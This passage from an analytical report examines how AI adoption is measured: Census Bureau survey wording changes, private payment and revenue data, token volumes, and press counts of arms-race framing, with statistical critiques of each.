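The fivefold ratio may also be wrong for the United States. It compares total AI use with use for production, which Eurostat listed as one purpose alongside others such as marketing and administration. An American consultant who saw no such list could reasonably have counted almost any use of AI as producing a service. The old BTOS rate would then have included much of the use that Eurostat files under other purposes, and multiplying it by five would count that use twice. The small jump in professional services and the large one in manufacturing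 both fit this explanation. If it is correct, the first wording missed somewhat less than half of the AI use that the second one detects, which is a serious undercount but well below the four-fifths implied by the fivefold ratio.

### Growth under the second wording

The second wording lasted for 24 surveys, or four full rounds of the six panels. Averaging Kent Applied's figures over each round removes much of the noise.

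| Two-week periods ending | Average share using AI | Gain on previous round | Users per other firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 16, 2025 to January 25, 2026 | 17.9% | | 0.22 |
| February 8 to April 19, 2026 | 18.9% | 1.0 points | 0.23 |
| May 3 to July 12, 2026 | 20.8% | 1.9 points | 0.26 |
| July 26 to October 4, 2026 | 23.3% | 2.5 points | 0.30 |

The gains grew from round to round, and the ratio in the last column rose by about 7, 12 and then 16 percent. So adoption accelerated during 2026, by more than an ordinary S-curve would produce. The increase in the gains from 1.0 to 1.9 points is the more reliable evidence, because the first three rounds used the same sample and wording. The last round coincided with the annual change of sample. The rate didn't visibly jump at the changeover, moving from 21.5 to 21.8 percent, and it then climbed to 24.6 percent within ten weeks.

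AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees, but showed no statistically significant change among smaller ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. Use in the information sector (39.7 percent) and in finance (33.9 percent) did not change significantly either. Five months was too short to detect growth in many parts of the economy, even with a survey of this size.

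Businesses again predicted their own AI use well. In the winter of 2025–26, 22 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and 21.7 percent were using it at the end of June. Firms had thus planned part of the acceleration of 2026.

### "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in government use. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

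The Census Bureau changed its questionnaire from October 19. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the question now asks about use of "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Its examples used to be technologies, such as machine learning, but are now mostly tasks, including marketing, coding, customer service and forecasting.

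The Bureau therefore made two changes at once. An unfamiliar name might lead some firms that use AI to answer no, while familiar tasks might remind others that they do use it. These effects could offset each other, so a small net effect would not show that either one was small.

The rate was 24.2 and then 25.0 percent in the first two surveys under the new name, after 24.6 percent in the last survey under the old one. If it had kept rising as it had since late July, the two results would have been about 25.2 and 25.7 percent. The wording may explain these shortfalls of about 1.0 and 0.7 points, but two surveys are too few to tell, and the rate had fallen by 1.4 points between two surveys in January and February 2026, when the question had not changed.

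The share of firms that did not know whether they used AI changed more clearly. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts it at 13.9 percent after the renaming, about three points higher than in late 2025, and adds that nobody has established a link to the new name. Confusion over the term is still the most obvious possible explanation.

The Bureau includes "do not know" answers in the total when it calculates the adoption rate. A firm that switches to "do not know" therefore lowers the rate if it previously answered "yes" and leaves it unchanged if it previously answered "no." Since the rate hardly moved, either most of the newly uncertain firms would previously have answered "no," or new users made up for the ones who became unsure.

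### The chart of large firms retreating

In September 2025, commentators briefly cited the survey as evidence that the AI boom was ending. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, published a chart of AI use by firm size, with each point averaging six surveys. Apollo's *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies* reported that use had been declining among companies with more than 250 employees. Tom's Hardware's *AI adoption rate is declining among large companies* estimated from the chart that their use had fallen from roughly 13.5 percent in June to about 12 percent at the end of August, and reported that use had also fallen in most groups of smaller firms. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* put the peak just under 14 percent and called the decline small and perhaps temporary.

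Two days after the chart appeared, Kahn (2025) went further in *Is the AI bubble about to burst?*, presenting it as a Census Bureau finding that AI adoption was declining, although the national rate was still well above its level a year earlier. Fortune (2025) then reported that adoption at large firms had risen from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 9.2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 before falling. Those appear to be the figures for firms of all sizes, since 3.7 percent was the national rate in September 2023 and Apollo's chart showed large firms above 13 percent by mid-2025.

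Sampling noise could account for much of the decline. Firms with 250 or more employees supplied 2.2 percent of BTOS responses in late 2025, or about 440 per survey. At a true rate of 13 percent, the standard error for a group of that size is 1.6 points. The change between two six-survey averages taken two months apart has a standard error of about 0.75 points, so a fall of 1.5 to 2 points is at least two standard errors. Chance would seldom produce such a fall in a comparison chosen beforehand. But Apollo's chart had seven lines, and readers measured the drop from the highest point of one of them, which makes a chance fall of that size more likely.

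The change of sample on July 14 may also help explain the decline. Given the survey's publication schedule, the last point on the chart should have averaged three surveys from the old sample and three from the new. The Bureau's weights might not have evened out the differences between the samples. They put all firms with 20 or more employees into a single size class, so they would have left a change in the mix of very large firms responding largely uncorrected. This explanation fits the timing if the peak came in July, as Willison reads the chart, but not if the decline had already begun in June.

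There may also have been a real slowdown. Allen found that growth slowed in the second quarter, before the new sample was introduced, and that finding covers the whole country, where the numbers are much larger. Most likely, adoption grew more slowly in the spring, and the sample of large firms, which was small and had been partly replaced, then made the slowdown look like a fall.

Willison redrew the chart a year later with data up to October 2026. Under the second wording, the share of firms with 250 or more employees that used AI rose from around 30 percent in February to 40.7 percent in October, so large firms were clearly not abandoning AI in 2026. What they did in the summer of 2025 remains unclear, because the jump from 12 to 30 percent combines the effect of the new question with any recovery, and the old question ended before anyone could see whether the dip would reverse.

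### Why the Bureau started a new series

The Bureau changed the question because many businesses had misunderstood it. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation, which draws on interviews with respondents. Some businesses did not see themselves as producers of goods or services and assumed the question did not apply to them. Others said no at first but later in the interview described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. The Bureau was also preparing a longer set of questions on AI. Its filing *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* records two rounds of test interviews, finished in June 2025, and an expansion beyond production to other business functions.

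Ramp, a company that handles business spending, publishes its own adoption rate based on what its customers buy, so it gains when the official figure looks wrong. But the Bureau's own interviews show that Ramp's criticism of the old wording was sound. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, supported the change but reported that a Census economist who worked on the survey had opposed it. The main objection was that it meant starting over and losing the ability to track the rise in adoption from 2023 to 2025.

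The first series still shows how adoption grew over two years under one definition, so Kharazian's remark that such a change makes the earlier data essentially worthless is too strong. However, the pace before November 2025 can no longer be compared with the pace after it. In the last year of the first wording, adoption rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 percent. Under the second wording, it rose at an annual rate of 7.8 points, or 47 percent, between the first and last rounds in the table above. Growth therefore appears faster after the change when measured in points but slower in percentage terms. Neither comparison is valid, because the broader question starts from a higher level and picks up different firms.

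Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 would not make them comparable with the new ones, because the right multiplier was about 1.5 in professional services, 2.6 in manufacturing and roughly 2.5 among the largest firms. It probably also changed over time, because the AI tools of 2023 and 2025 suited different kinds of work. In *Firms using AI*, Poleg handles this by drawing two separate lines and warning readers not to treat the jump between them as growth.

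The Bureau could have kept the old and new results comparable by asking both questions for a while. Sending each wording to half of a single panel would have produced about 10,000 answers to each, enough to measure the national effect of the change to within about one percentage point. Measuring the effect for each industry or size of firm would have taken several more surveys. Instead, the published series switches questions without an overlap, in 2025 and again in 2026.

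## Worker surveys, payment records and company revenue

At the end of 2025, about 18 percent of American firms used AI, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that used AI. Allen compared these three estimates in the Federal Reserve note of April 2026. The first comes from BTOS. The second comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked 5,000 to 6,000 people about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. The third comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked 1,032 business executives about AI in November 2025.

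### An economy of ten firms

Estimates this far apart can all be correct. For example, an economy might have ten firms and 100 workers: eight shops with three employees each, a builder with 16 and a bank with 60. Only the builder and the bank use AI, and half the staff at each use it.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of firms use AI? | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| What share of workers use AI? | 8 + 30 of 100 | 38% |
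| What share of workers are at a firm that uses AI? | 16 + 60 of 100 | 76% |

The American economy is similarly uneven. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of all firms but account for 56 percent of employment, and they are the most likely to use AI.

Weighting can also change whether adoption seems to speed up. Suppose the bank took up AI in the first year, the builder in the second and three shops in the third. The firm-weighted rate would rise from 0 to 10, 20 and then 50 percent, with yearly gains of 10, 10 and 30 points. The employment-weighted rate would rise from 0 to 60, 76 and then 85 percent, with gains of 60, 16 and 9 points. The same five adoptions would look like an acceleration when weighted by firm and a slowdown when weighted by employment.

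### What weighting leaves unexplained

Allen thinks the gaps most likely come mainly from differences in the samples and in the unit counted. Census Bureau data allow a check on the second. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the same Census answers by firm and by employment, which gives rates of 18 percent and 32 percent. Weighting therefore accounts for only 14 of the 60 points between 18 and 78 percent. Even among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the employment-weighted rate is only 60 to 70 percent, so reweighting the Census answers by size and industry could not produce 78 percent.

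Most of the remaining gap probably comes from what the surveys asked and who answered. The Atlanta Fed showed executives a list of seven technologies that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, so a warehouse with robots but no chatbot would count as a user. For large language models alone, the employment-weighted rate was 54 percent. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

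The Atlanta Fed (2026) later wrote that 78 percent of US firms were using AI, but that figure is the share of employment at firms using AI. The unweighted share of firms using AI in its survey was 69 percent, and the sample had a far higher proportion of large firms than the country does.

The worker survey doesn't match the Census figures any better. If 41 percent of workers use generative AI in their jobs but only 32 percent work at firms that report using AI, some people must be using it at firms that count as non-users. The Census paper found that workers used AI for work tasks in 23 percent of firms, so at least 5 percent of firms had staff using AI but did not report using it in any business function. Firms where workers used AI accounted for 41 percent of employment, but that would match the worker survey only if nearly everyone at those firms used it. The worker survey also includes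 people BTOS leaves out, such as the self-employed, which may explain part of the mismatch.

### How many people use AI and how much they use it

Adoption rates measure how many firms or people use AI, but not how much each of them uses it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) covered both in a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but use averaged only 1.5 hours.

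About nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. This is consistent with such light use, and it is weak evidence of how fast the models had improved, since a much better model has no effect on a firm that hardly uses it. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

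Seventy-five percent of respondents thought their firm would use AI at some point in the next three years, only six percentage points above the current rate. If they are right, the share answering yes when asked whether their firm uses AI will barely change over those years, even if every firm that already uses AI comes to use ten times as much.

In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share of workers using generative AI for their job rose from 31.0 percent in November 2024 to 40.7 percent in November 2025. The share who had used it daily in the previous week rose from 9.1 to 12.0 percent, so daily users made up 29 percent of all users in both years. Workers may still have come to rely on AI more heavily, because someone who replaced one question a day with an hour of delegated work would count as a daily user both times.

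Allen reports that use at work grew more in the last quarter of that year than in any earlier quarter of the survey. Growth may have accelerated, but a survey of this size can barely detect such a change. In a simple random sample of 5,500 people, a reading near 40 percent has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Comparing one quarter's gain with the next takes three readings and uses the middle one twice, so the standard error of the difference is √6 times as large, or about 1.6 points. The average gain was only 2.4 points a quarter, so growth would have to more than double from one quarter to the next before chance became an unlikely explanation.

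### The personal computer and the internet

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming compared generative AI with the personal computer and the internet. They dated generative AI and the personal computer from their first mass-market products, ChatGPT in November 2022 and the IBM PC in August 1981, and the internet from 1995, when it opened fully to commercial traffic. About two years after ChatGPT's release, nearly 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. The internet had reached about 20 percent after two years, and the personal computer about 20 percent after three. At work, however, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the personal computer.

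The result depends on the start dates. Companies were already selling ready-made home computers in 1977, and counting from then would change the computer's three years to seven and make generative AI look even faster. Counting generative AI from GPT-3 in 2020 would change its two years to four and remove much of its lead. The start dates are debatable for all three technologies because each existed for years before most people could easily use it.

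The costs differed too. A household in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, whereas ChatGPT's first users needed only a free account and a device they already owned. The comparison is good evidence that generative AI reached people quickly, but it gives only one average speed for each technology, so it can't show whether AI's spread was speeding up.

### The Ramp AI Index

Payment records do not depend on what a respondent considers AI. Ramp (2026) bases its AI Index on card and invoice payments by more than 85,000 American businesses that use its services. Ramp's software reads the receipts and bills, and a business counts as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product. In September 2026 the adoption rate was 55.9 percent, up 12.1 percentage points from a year earlier.

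The index misses free tools and staff who use personal accounts. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that it also misses AI features built into other software. The index can also overstate use because, as Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026*, a payment does not establish that anyone used the product.

The larger problem is that Ramp's customers are not typical of American businesses. Ramp acknowledges that most American firms are smaller than its typical customer and that its customers grow faster and are more open to new technology, though it predicts that other businesses will follow them. The St. Louis Fed nevertheless presented the index as showing that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI. In BTOS, which represents firms of all sizes, fewer than a quarter used it that month.

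Ramp's sample has also grown from just over 30,000 businesses when Ramp (2025) launched the index, and new customers may differ from old ones. In 2026, Ramp revised its method to capture more of large companies' spending. Either change could move the rate even if no business changed its behavior.

Short pauses in Ramp's index have been poor predictors of later adoption. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported that the rate had held at 45 percent in November 2025 and asked whether the bubble was popping, without saying that it was. Adoption then rose by about ten points within a year. Ramp has also been too optimistic. Its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* justified a new focus on spending by saying that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". In October 2026 the rate rose one point, to 56.8 percent, and at that speed it would take more than three and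 a half years to reach 100 percent.

### Spending, prices and tokens

Spending is a measure of how deeply businesses have adopted AI, and it is extremely uneven. In September 2026, the median business paying for AI spent $15.70 per employee per month, while the median among the top 1 percent was $9,568. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) estimates that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. In Ramp's data, the top 1 percent of paying firms is roughly 500 companies, mostly venture-backed and concentrated in technology, finance and technical services. If these companies cut back together, total spending can fall even while thousands of other firms buy their first subscriptions.

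Early figures for such a small group are also unreliable. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) put the top group's August spending at $7,205 per employee, down 9.7 percent from July, and warned that later transactions might change the result. Ramp's index later gave $8,568 for August, an upward revision of 19 percent, or about twice the size of the reported fall. July's figure may have risen too, so it is unclear whether the top group really cut its spending in August.

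Total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65 percent in October, to a new peak. Spending on tokens had barely grown in the previous two months, according to 许 in *AI交易裂缝扩大*, a Chinese news report on Ramp's data. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and heavy users pay by the token. In the week ending October 23, token spending was 8.9 percent higher than in the corresponding week of September, but over the whole month it rose 2.1 percent for OpenAI and 0.5 percent for Anthropic.

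Spending is price multiplied by volume, and in 2026 price fell while volume grew. Between those two weeks, token volume rose 37.1 percent but spending rose only 8.9 percent, so the average price must have fallen by about 21 percent (1.089/1.371 = 0.79). It had already dropped 41 percent between March and September. Total spending can therefore stay flat while use grows fast.

Token volume is also a flawed measure of AI use. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the company, which gives developers access to many firms' models, handled 5.4 trillion tokens in a week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in a week of late November 2026, a 46-fold increase. Over the same period, the share sent by agents rose from 19 to 79 percent. Together, these figures imply that tokens sent by agents grew about 190-fold and other tokens about 12-fold. An agent may reread its own work dozens or hundreds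 of times during one task, so the 46-fold rise greatly overstates the growth in work done. Some of the rise may also come from new customers who previously bought their tokens elsewhere.

Most of this agent use still seems to follow the working week. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of businesses' token use fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. He concludes that employees start and supervise most AI use during working hours. Agents working alone could produce the same pattern if customers' requests arrived mainly on weekdays, but the fall is evidence against a large shift to agents that run around the clock.

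### Company revenue

Revenue covers all customers, including the individuals and foreign companies missing from Ramp's data. Todd prefers it to any benchmark because customers have to pay, which makes it hard to game. He found that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized eightfold rate in early 2026. This speed-up came largely from Anthropic's rising share of the total.

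The figure for 2026 is much less reliable than the other two because it extrapolates a few months to a year. Annualizing a quarter's growth means raising it to the fourth power, which magnifies any error. Todd put Anthropic's annualized growth in the first three months of 2026 at 81-fold, which corresponds to revenue tripling in the quarter (3⁴ = 81). If revenue had grown 2.8-fold instead, the annualized figure would have been 61-fold. Todd doubted that such growth could last, because there was not enough computing power to serve the customers.

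He left open whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year after catching up with OpenAI. Early signs suggested it would not. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reported that Anthropic's growth in dollars had stalled in the third quarter. If the company added no more revenue than in the previous quarter, its percentage growth fell because its revenue base was larger.

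OpenAI's slowdown was sharper. Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below what the company had hoped for. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) takes these figures from the Wall Street Journal. Between the second and third quarters, revenue had grown by 50 percent, a pace that would multiply it fivefold in a year. The headline of *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) understates the slowdown, because revenue itself stagnated and its growth rate fell to about zero.

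OpenAI calculates "annualized revenue" by adding its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products, based on recent use, so the figure is not money received over a year. The definition can also change. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, covered an October correction that alarmed investors. Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that the earlier figure of $70 billion had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Comparing September's $70 billion with November's $50 billion would therefore show a 29 percent fall that never happened. Adding OpenAI's revenue to Anthropic's can also mix two accounting methods.

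Landymore attributes the flat revenue to the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and to customers who did not increase their spending. Price cuts may also have contributed, since 许 reports that OpenAI cut the prices of two models by up to 80 percent in July. One company's revenue can also stall because a rival has taken its customers. All of these can happen without AI progress slowing, and cheaper models may even be a result of progress.

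### Which measures could show a change of pace

The Atlanta Fed had asked its AI questions only once by the time of Allen's comparison, so its 78 percent figure cannot show change over time. The other adoption measures have trends, and expressing each as a ratio of users to non-users makes them comparable despite their different levels.

| Measure | Start | End | Growth in users per non-user, per year |
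|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using generative AI (Real-Time Population Survey) | 31.0%, November 2024 | 40.7%, November 2025 | 1.5-fold |
| Businesses paying for AI (Ramp) | 43.8%, September 2025 | 55.9%, September 2026 | 1.6-fold |
| Firms using AI (BTOS, second wording) | 17.9%, winter 2025–26 | 23.3%, late summer 2026 | 1.6-fold |

The rates are surprisingly close given how much the levels differ, although the periods only partly overlap and some of the agreement may be luck. Adoption seems to have spread at a similar speed among workers, Ramp's customers and American firms in general, with each group at a different stage of adoption.

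This also helps reconcile two reports from the summer of 2026. Ramp said in its update for August that adoption growth was slowing, while the gains in BTOS were getting larger. Ramp's customers had passed the halfway point of the S-curve, after which gains shrink, and American firms as a whole were still far below it, so the two trends could diverge even if the technology had not changed. The curve does not fully explain the larger BTOS gains, because the BTOS ratio itself grew faster from round to round. Of the adoption measures, BTOS gives the best evidence of acceleration in 2026, but only for the months since November 2025.

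Revenue has no ceiling at 100 percent, so it could show acceleration for longer. The faster growth of 2025 is the strongest evidence here because it rests on a comparison of two complete years, and it shows that demand for the leading companies' products accelerated. The eightfold rate of early 2026 probably did not last the year, given OpenAI's flat autumn and the signs of slower growth at Anthropic. Determining whether the use of AI also slowed would require separating volume from price across all the major providers, including Google, and none of them publishes the necessary figures.

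## How often the press calls AI an arms race

Journalists often describe AI development as a race between countries or companies. In August 2017 Wired ran the headline "For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race", and the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg soon ran similar ones. In media research, a frame is a recurring way of presenting a subject. The competition frame presents AI as a contest between two or more actors, and researchers can count its appearances by searching for its typical wording.

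The most extensive count comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. The count began in 2020 with *Mainframes*, a study of more than 4,000 articles from the news agency Reuters, the defense news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. The number of articles that framed AI as a competition had grown since 2012, but their share of all AI articles had peaked in 2015. Most of them used the frame to explain the state of the world. A growing share used it to argue for a change of policy or criticized the frame itself.

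### CSET's larger count

A year later the group widened its search in *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), which covered 7.9 million English-language articles that 325 American news outlets, trade publications and press-release services published from 2012 to 2020. The group selected articles that mentioned "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and looked for terms such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "Sputnik" within 20 characters (about three or four words) of the mention. Sputnik was the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 set off the space race.

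They found 125,567 articles mentioning AI and 1,702 uses of the competition frame. They also found 688 uses of a frame about AI replacing human workers, 670 of one about an economic gold rush and 480 of one about killer robots. The share of AI articles using the competition frame peaked in 2015, then declined and levelled out. It was 1.3 percent in 2020, although that year accounted for 728 of the 1,702 uses.

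These figures let us separate the growth in race talk from the growth in coverage. If the 728 uses in 2020 were 1.3 percent of that year's AI articles, there were about 56,000 such articles (728/0.013). That leaves about 69,600 articles and 974 uses for the previous eight years.

| Period | Articles mentioning AI | Uses of the competition frame | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2019, average per year | about 8,700 | 122 | 1.4% |
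| 2020 | about 56,000 | 728 | 1.3% |

The competition frame appeared about 6.0 times as often in 2020 as in an average earlier year, but there were about 6.4 times as many articles mentioning AI, so the growth in coverage accounts for the entire increase. At the earlier rate of 1.4 percent, the frame would have appeared about 780 times in 2020, slightly more than it did.

Imbrie and colleagues nevertheless suggested that outlets for general readers had converged on the competition frame, but their counts offer little support for this. The frame's share of all uses of the four frames rose only from 47 percent before 2020 to 50 percent in 2020, and more than 95 percent of AI articles used none of the four.

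The surge in coverage in 2020 is uncertain. That year supplied about 45 percent of the AI articles from all nine years, but Imbrie and colleagues did not adjust for changes in which sources CSET's database held, so newly added sources could have inflated the total. They report that their main conclusions hold when they remove outlets that appear only in 2020. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found a different pattern in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, the last two of which were not in CSET's database. The number of articles with AI as a main subject in the three newspapers peaked in 2019, declined and did not surge until 2023.

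### Press releases in the count

PR Newswire, a service that distributes press releases, was the largest source of the competition frame, with 380 of the 1,702 uses (22 percent). Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounted for 30 percent, so much of what the study measured was companies' own publicity.

Press releases were still less likely than other articles to mention a race. Imbrie and colleagues give each large source's share of all AI articles, which makes it possible to estimate how often each source mentioned a race.

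| Source | AI articles, 2012 to 2020 | Uses of the competition frame | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR Newswire | about 35,200 | 380 | 1.1% |
| PRWeb | about 12,600 | 99 | 0.8% |
| Business Wire | about 6,300 | 30 | 0.5% |
| Forbes | about 7,500 | 230 | 3.1% |
| The New York Times | about 3,800 | 105 | 2.8% |

The share was about 0.9 percent across the three press-release services and about 1.7 percent across all other sources. This difference weakens the finding that race talk levelled out, because a growing proportion of press releases would have pulled the overall share down. For example, if press releases had gone from 30 to 50 percent of AI articles, the overall share would have fallen from about 1.45 to 1.3 percent even if no writer had changed habits. Journalists could therefore have been writing about a race more often while the overall share stayed flat. Yearly figures for each type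 of source would show whether this happened, but the published totals combine all nine years.

### What a keyword search misses and wrongly includes

Imbrie and colleagues checked a sample of 250 AI articles to see why so few contained a frame, and found "only six" that the search should have caught. But at that rate, 2.4 percent, the search may have missed about 2,900 of the roughly 122,000 articles without a detected frame, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,300 to 6,300.

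A 20-character rule will miss "an arms race between the two countries over AI", because the key words are too far apart. It will also include "AI joins the battle against fraud", which has nothing to do with rivalry. Articles that reject the frame are counted too, such as a 2019 Foreign Policy piece whose title alone, "Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race", meets the test.

The abbreviation "AI" is also a problem as a search term. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, left it out because it matched too much irrelevant material, such as authors' initials. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, kept it and retrieved 48,201 articles, some of them about Air India. After they filtered out articles in which AI was not a central topic, 8,924 remained, or 19 percent. If the same proportion held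 for CSET's articles from 2020, and all the race talk came from articles about AI, the competition frame would have appeared in about 7 percent of those articles, compared with 1.3 percent of the full set.

If errors like these stay constant, they distort the trend less than the level. A search that always misses half of the cases still shows whether the share is rising. But the vocabulary changes. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The slogan clearly frames AI as a competition, yet it contains none of the terms that Imbrie and colleagues list. Repeating their search unchanged in 2026 could therefore understate how much race talk had grown.

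Hand coding captures meaning better than automated analysis but limits how many articles a study can cover. Zai and colleagues used both methods on Swiss, German, British and American news from November 2020 to November 2022. The automated analysis identified topics fairly reliably but often missed which position a speaker took. It also overestimated the role of politicians, because an article can name people without quoting them. For the same reason, CSET's finding that Donald Trump was the person most often named in articles using the competition frame doesn't show that he was the person most often quoted in them.

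### Coverage after 2020

Later studies cover the years of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, but they measured different things. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A ‘New Arms Race’?*, analyzed 3,055 texts from the Washington Post and Hong Kong's South China Morning Post to compare how they portrayed the contest between the United States and China. The Washington Post appeared more critical of AI, while the South China Morning Post presented it as a driver of economic growth and global influence. Because the study compared newspapers, it does not show whether talk of a race became more common over time.

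João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied coverage of AI in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. They often compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change, and often described power struggles among governments, companies, experts and citizens. Magalhães argued that presenting AI as inevitable had served the interests of large technology companies. Readers of such coverage could easily conclude that AI was advancing fast, although an inevitable change can still be slow.

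ChatGPT's effect on the amount of coverage is clearer. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examines articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a 6.4-fold increase, although the abstract describes it as tenfold. The study tracked language about danger, not rivalry. The share of articles containing such language rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and their number rose from about 50 a month to about 377. As in CSET's data, most of this increase came from the greater volume of coverage (a factor of 6.4) rather than the higher share (a factor of 1.2).

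The next burst of race talk came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched recent OpenAI models at a fraction of the reported cost. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and the Columbia Journalism Review noted that much of the media coverage took the same geopolitical view. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from a British defense think tank, disputed the comparison and argued that the release was not a turning point. A search like CSET's would still count that title as another use of the competition frame.

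*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* tracks the volume, tone and themes of AI news in 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. One year is too short to establish whether any jump after DeepSeek lasted. McInerney (2024) writes in *Yellow Techno-Peril* that arms-race rhetoric had become increasingly prominent over the previous five years. That is plausible, and the number of articles using it almost certainly rose as AI news increased after ChatGPT. Whether their share also rose is unknown, because none of these researchers continued CSET's yearly count.

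### Who promoted the idea of a race

The companies and officials who spoke of a race often wanted something from the government. In its first study, CSET found that the Americans who most often urged action by calling AI development a race came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article from an AI news site, traces the American fear of losing to China to 2017. That year, China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Sam Altman of OpenAI also told US intelligence officials that year that China had started a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg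 of Facebook warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Scale AI, whose head bought the 2025 advertisement, had won a $249 million defense contract in 2022.

Transformer discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also funded CSET, and it names CSET among the organizations that shaped US policy toward China. The leading count of arms-race language therefore comes from an organization involved in that policy. This is no particular reason to distrust the numbers, since CSET warned that talk of an arms race could harm safety and cooperation, and its finding that the share stayed flat does little to support the idea of a growing rivalry.

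The lobbying also fits poorly with the timing of the press data. The share of articles using the competition frame peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the term "AI cold war" to a Wired article of October 2018, which described talk of a new arms race as pervasive in the American media by that summer. Yet CSET's series has no second peak in those years. Perhaps the campaign influenced officials more than newspapers, or the keyword search was too crude to detect its effect on the press.

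### Whether "arms race" is accurate

Critics also dispute what the warning assumes about China, since companies that profit from a warning may still be right. Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI. The Chinese government has also not moved to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a state effort to reach AGI first would probably require. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further, calling the US-China race largely a Western fiction and saying the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States.

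He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications on the "AI cold war" and found a related complaint that Americans exaggerate China's capabilities as they once exaggerated Soviet stocks of bombers and missiles. In one comparison from 2024, the United States had 61 notable machine-learning models and China had 15. The following year, DeepSeek weakened the argument that China's capabilities are exaggerated by matching leading American models despite US limits on chip exports to China. A count of models is also weak evidence of how close the best ones are.

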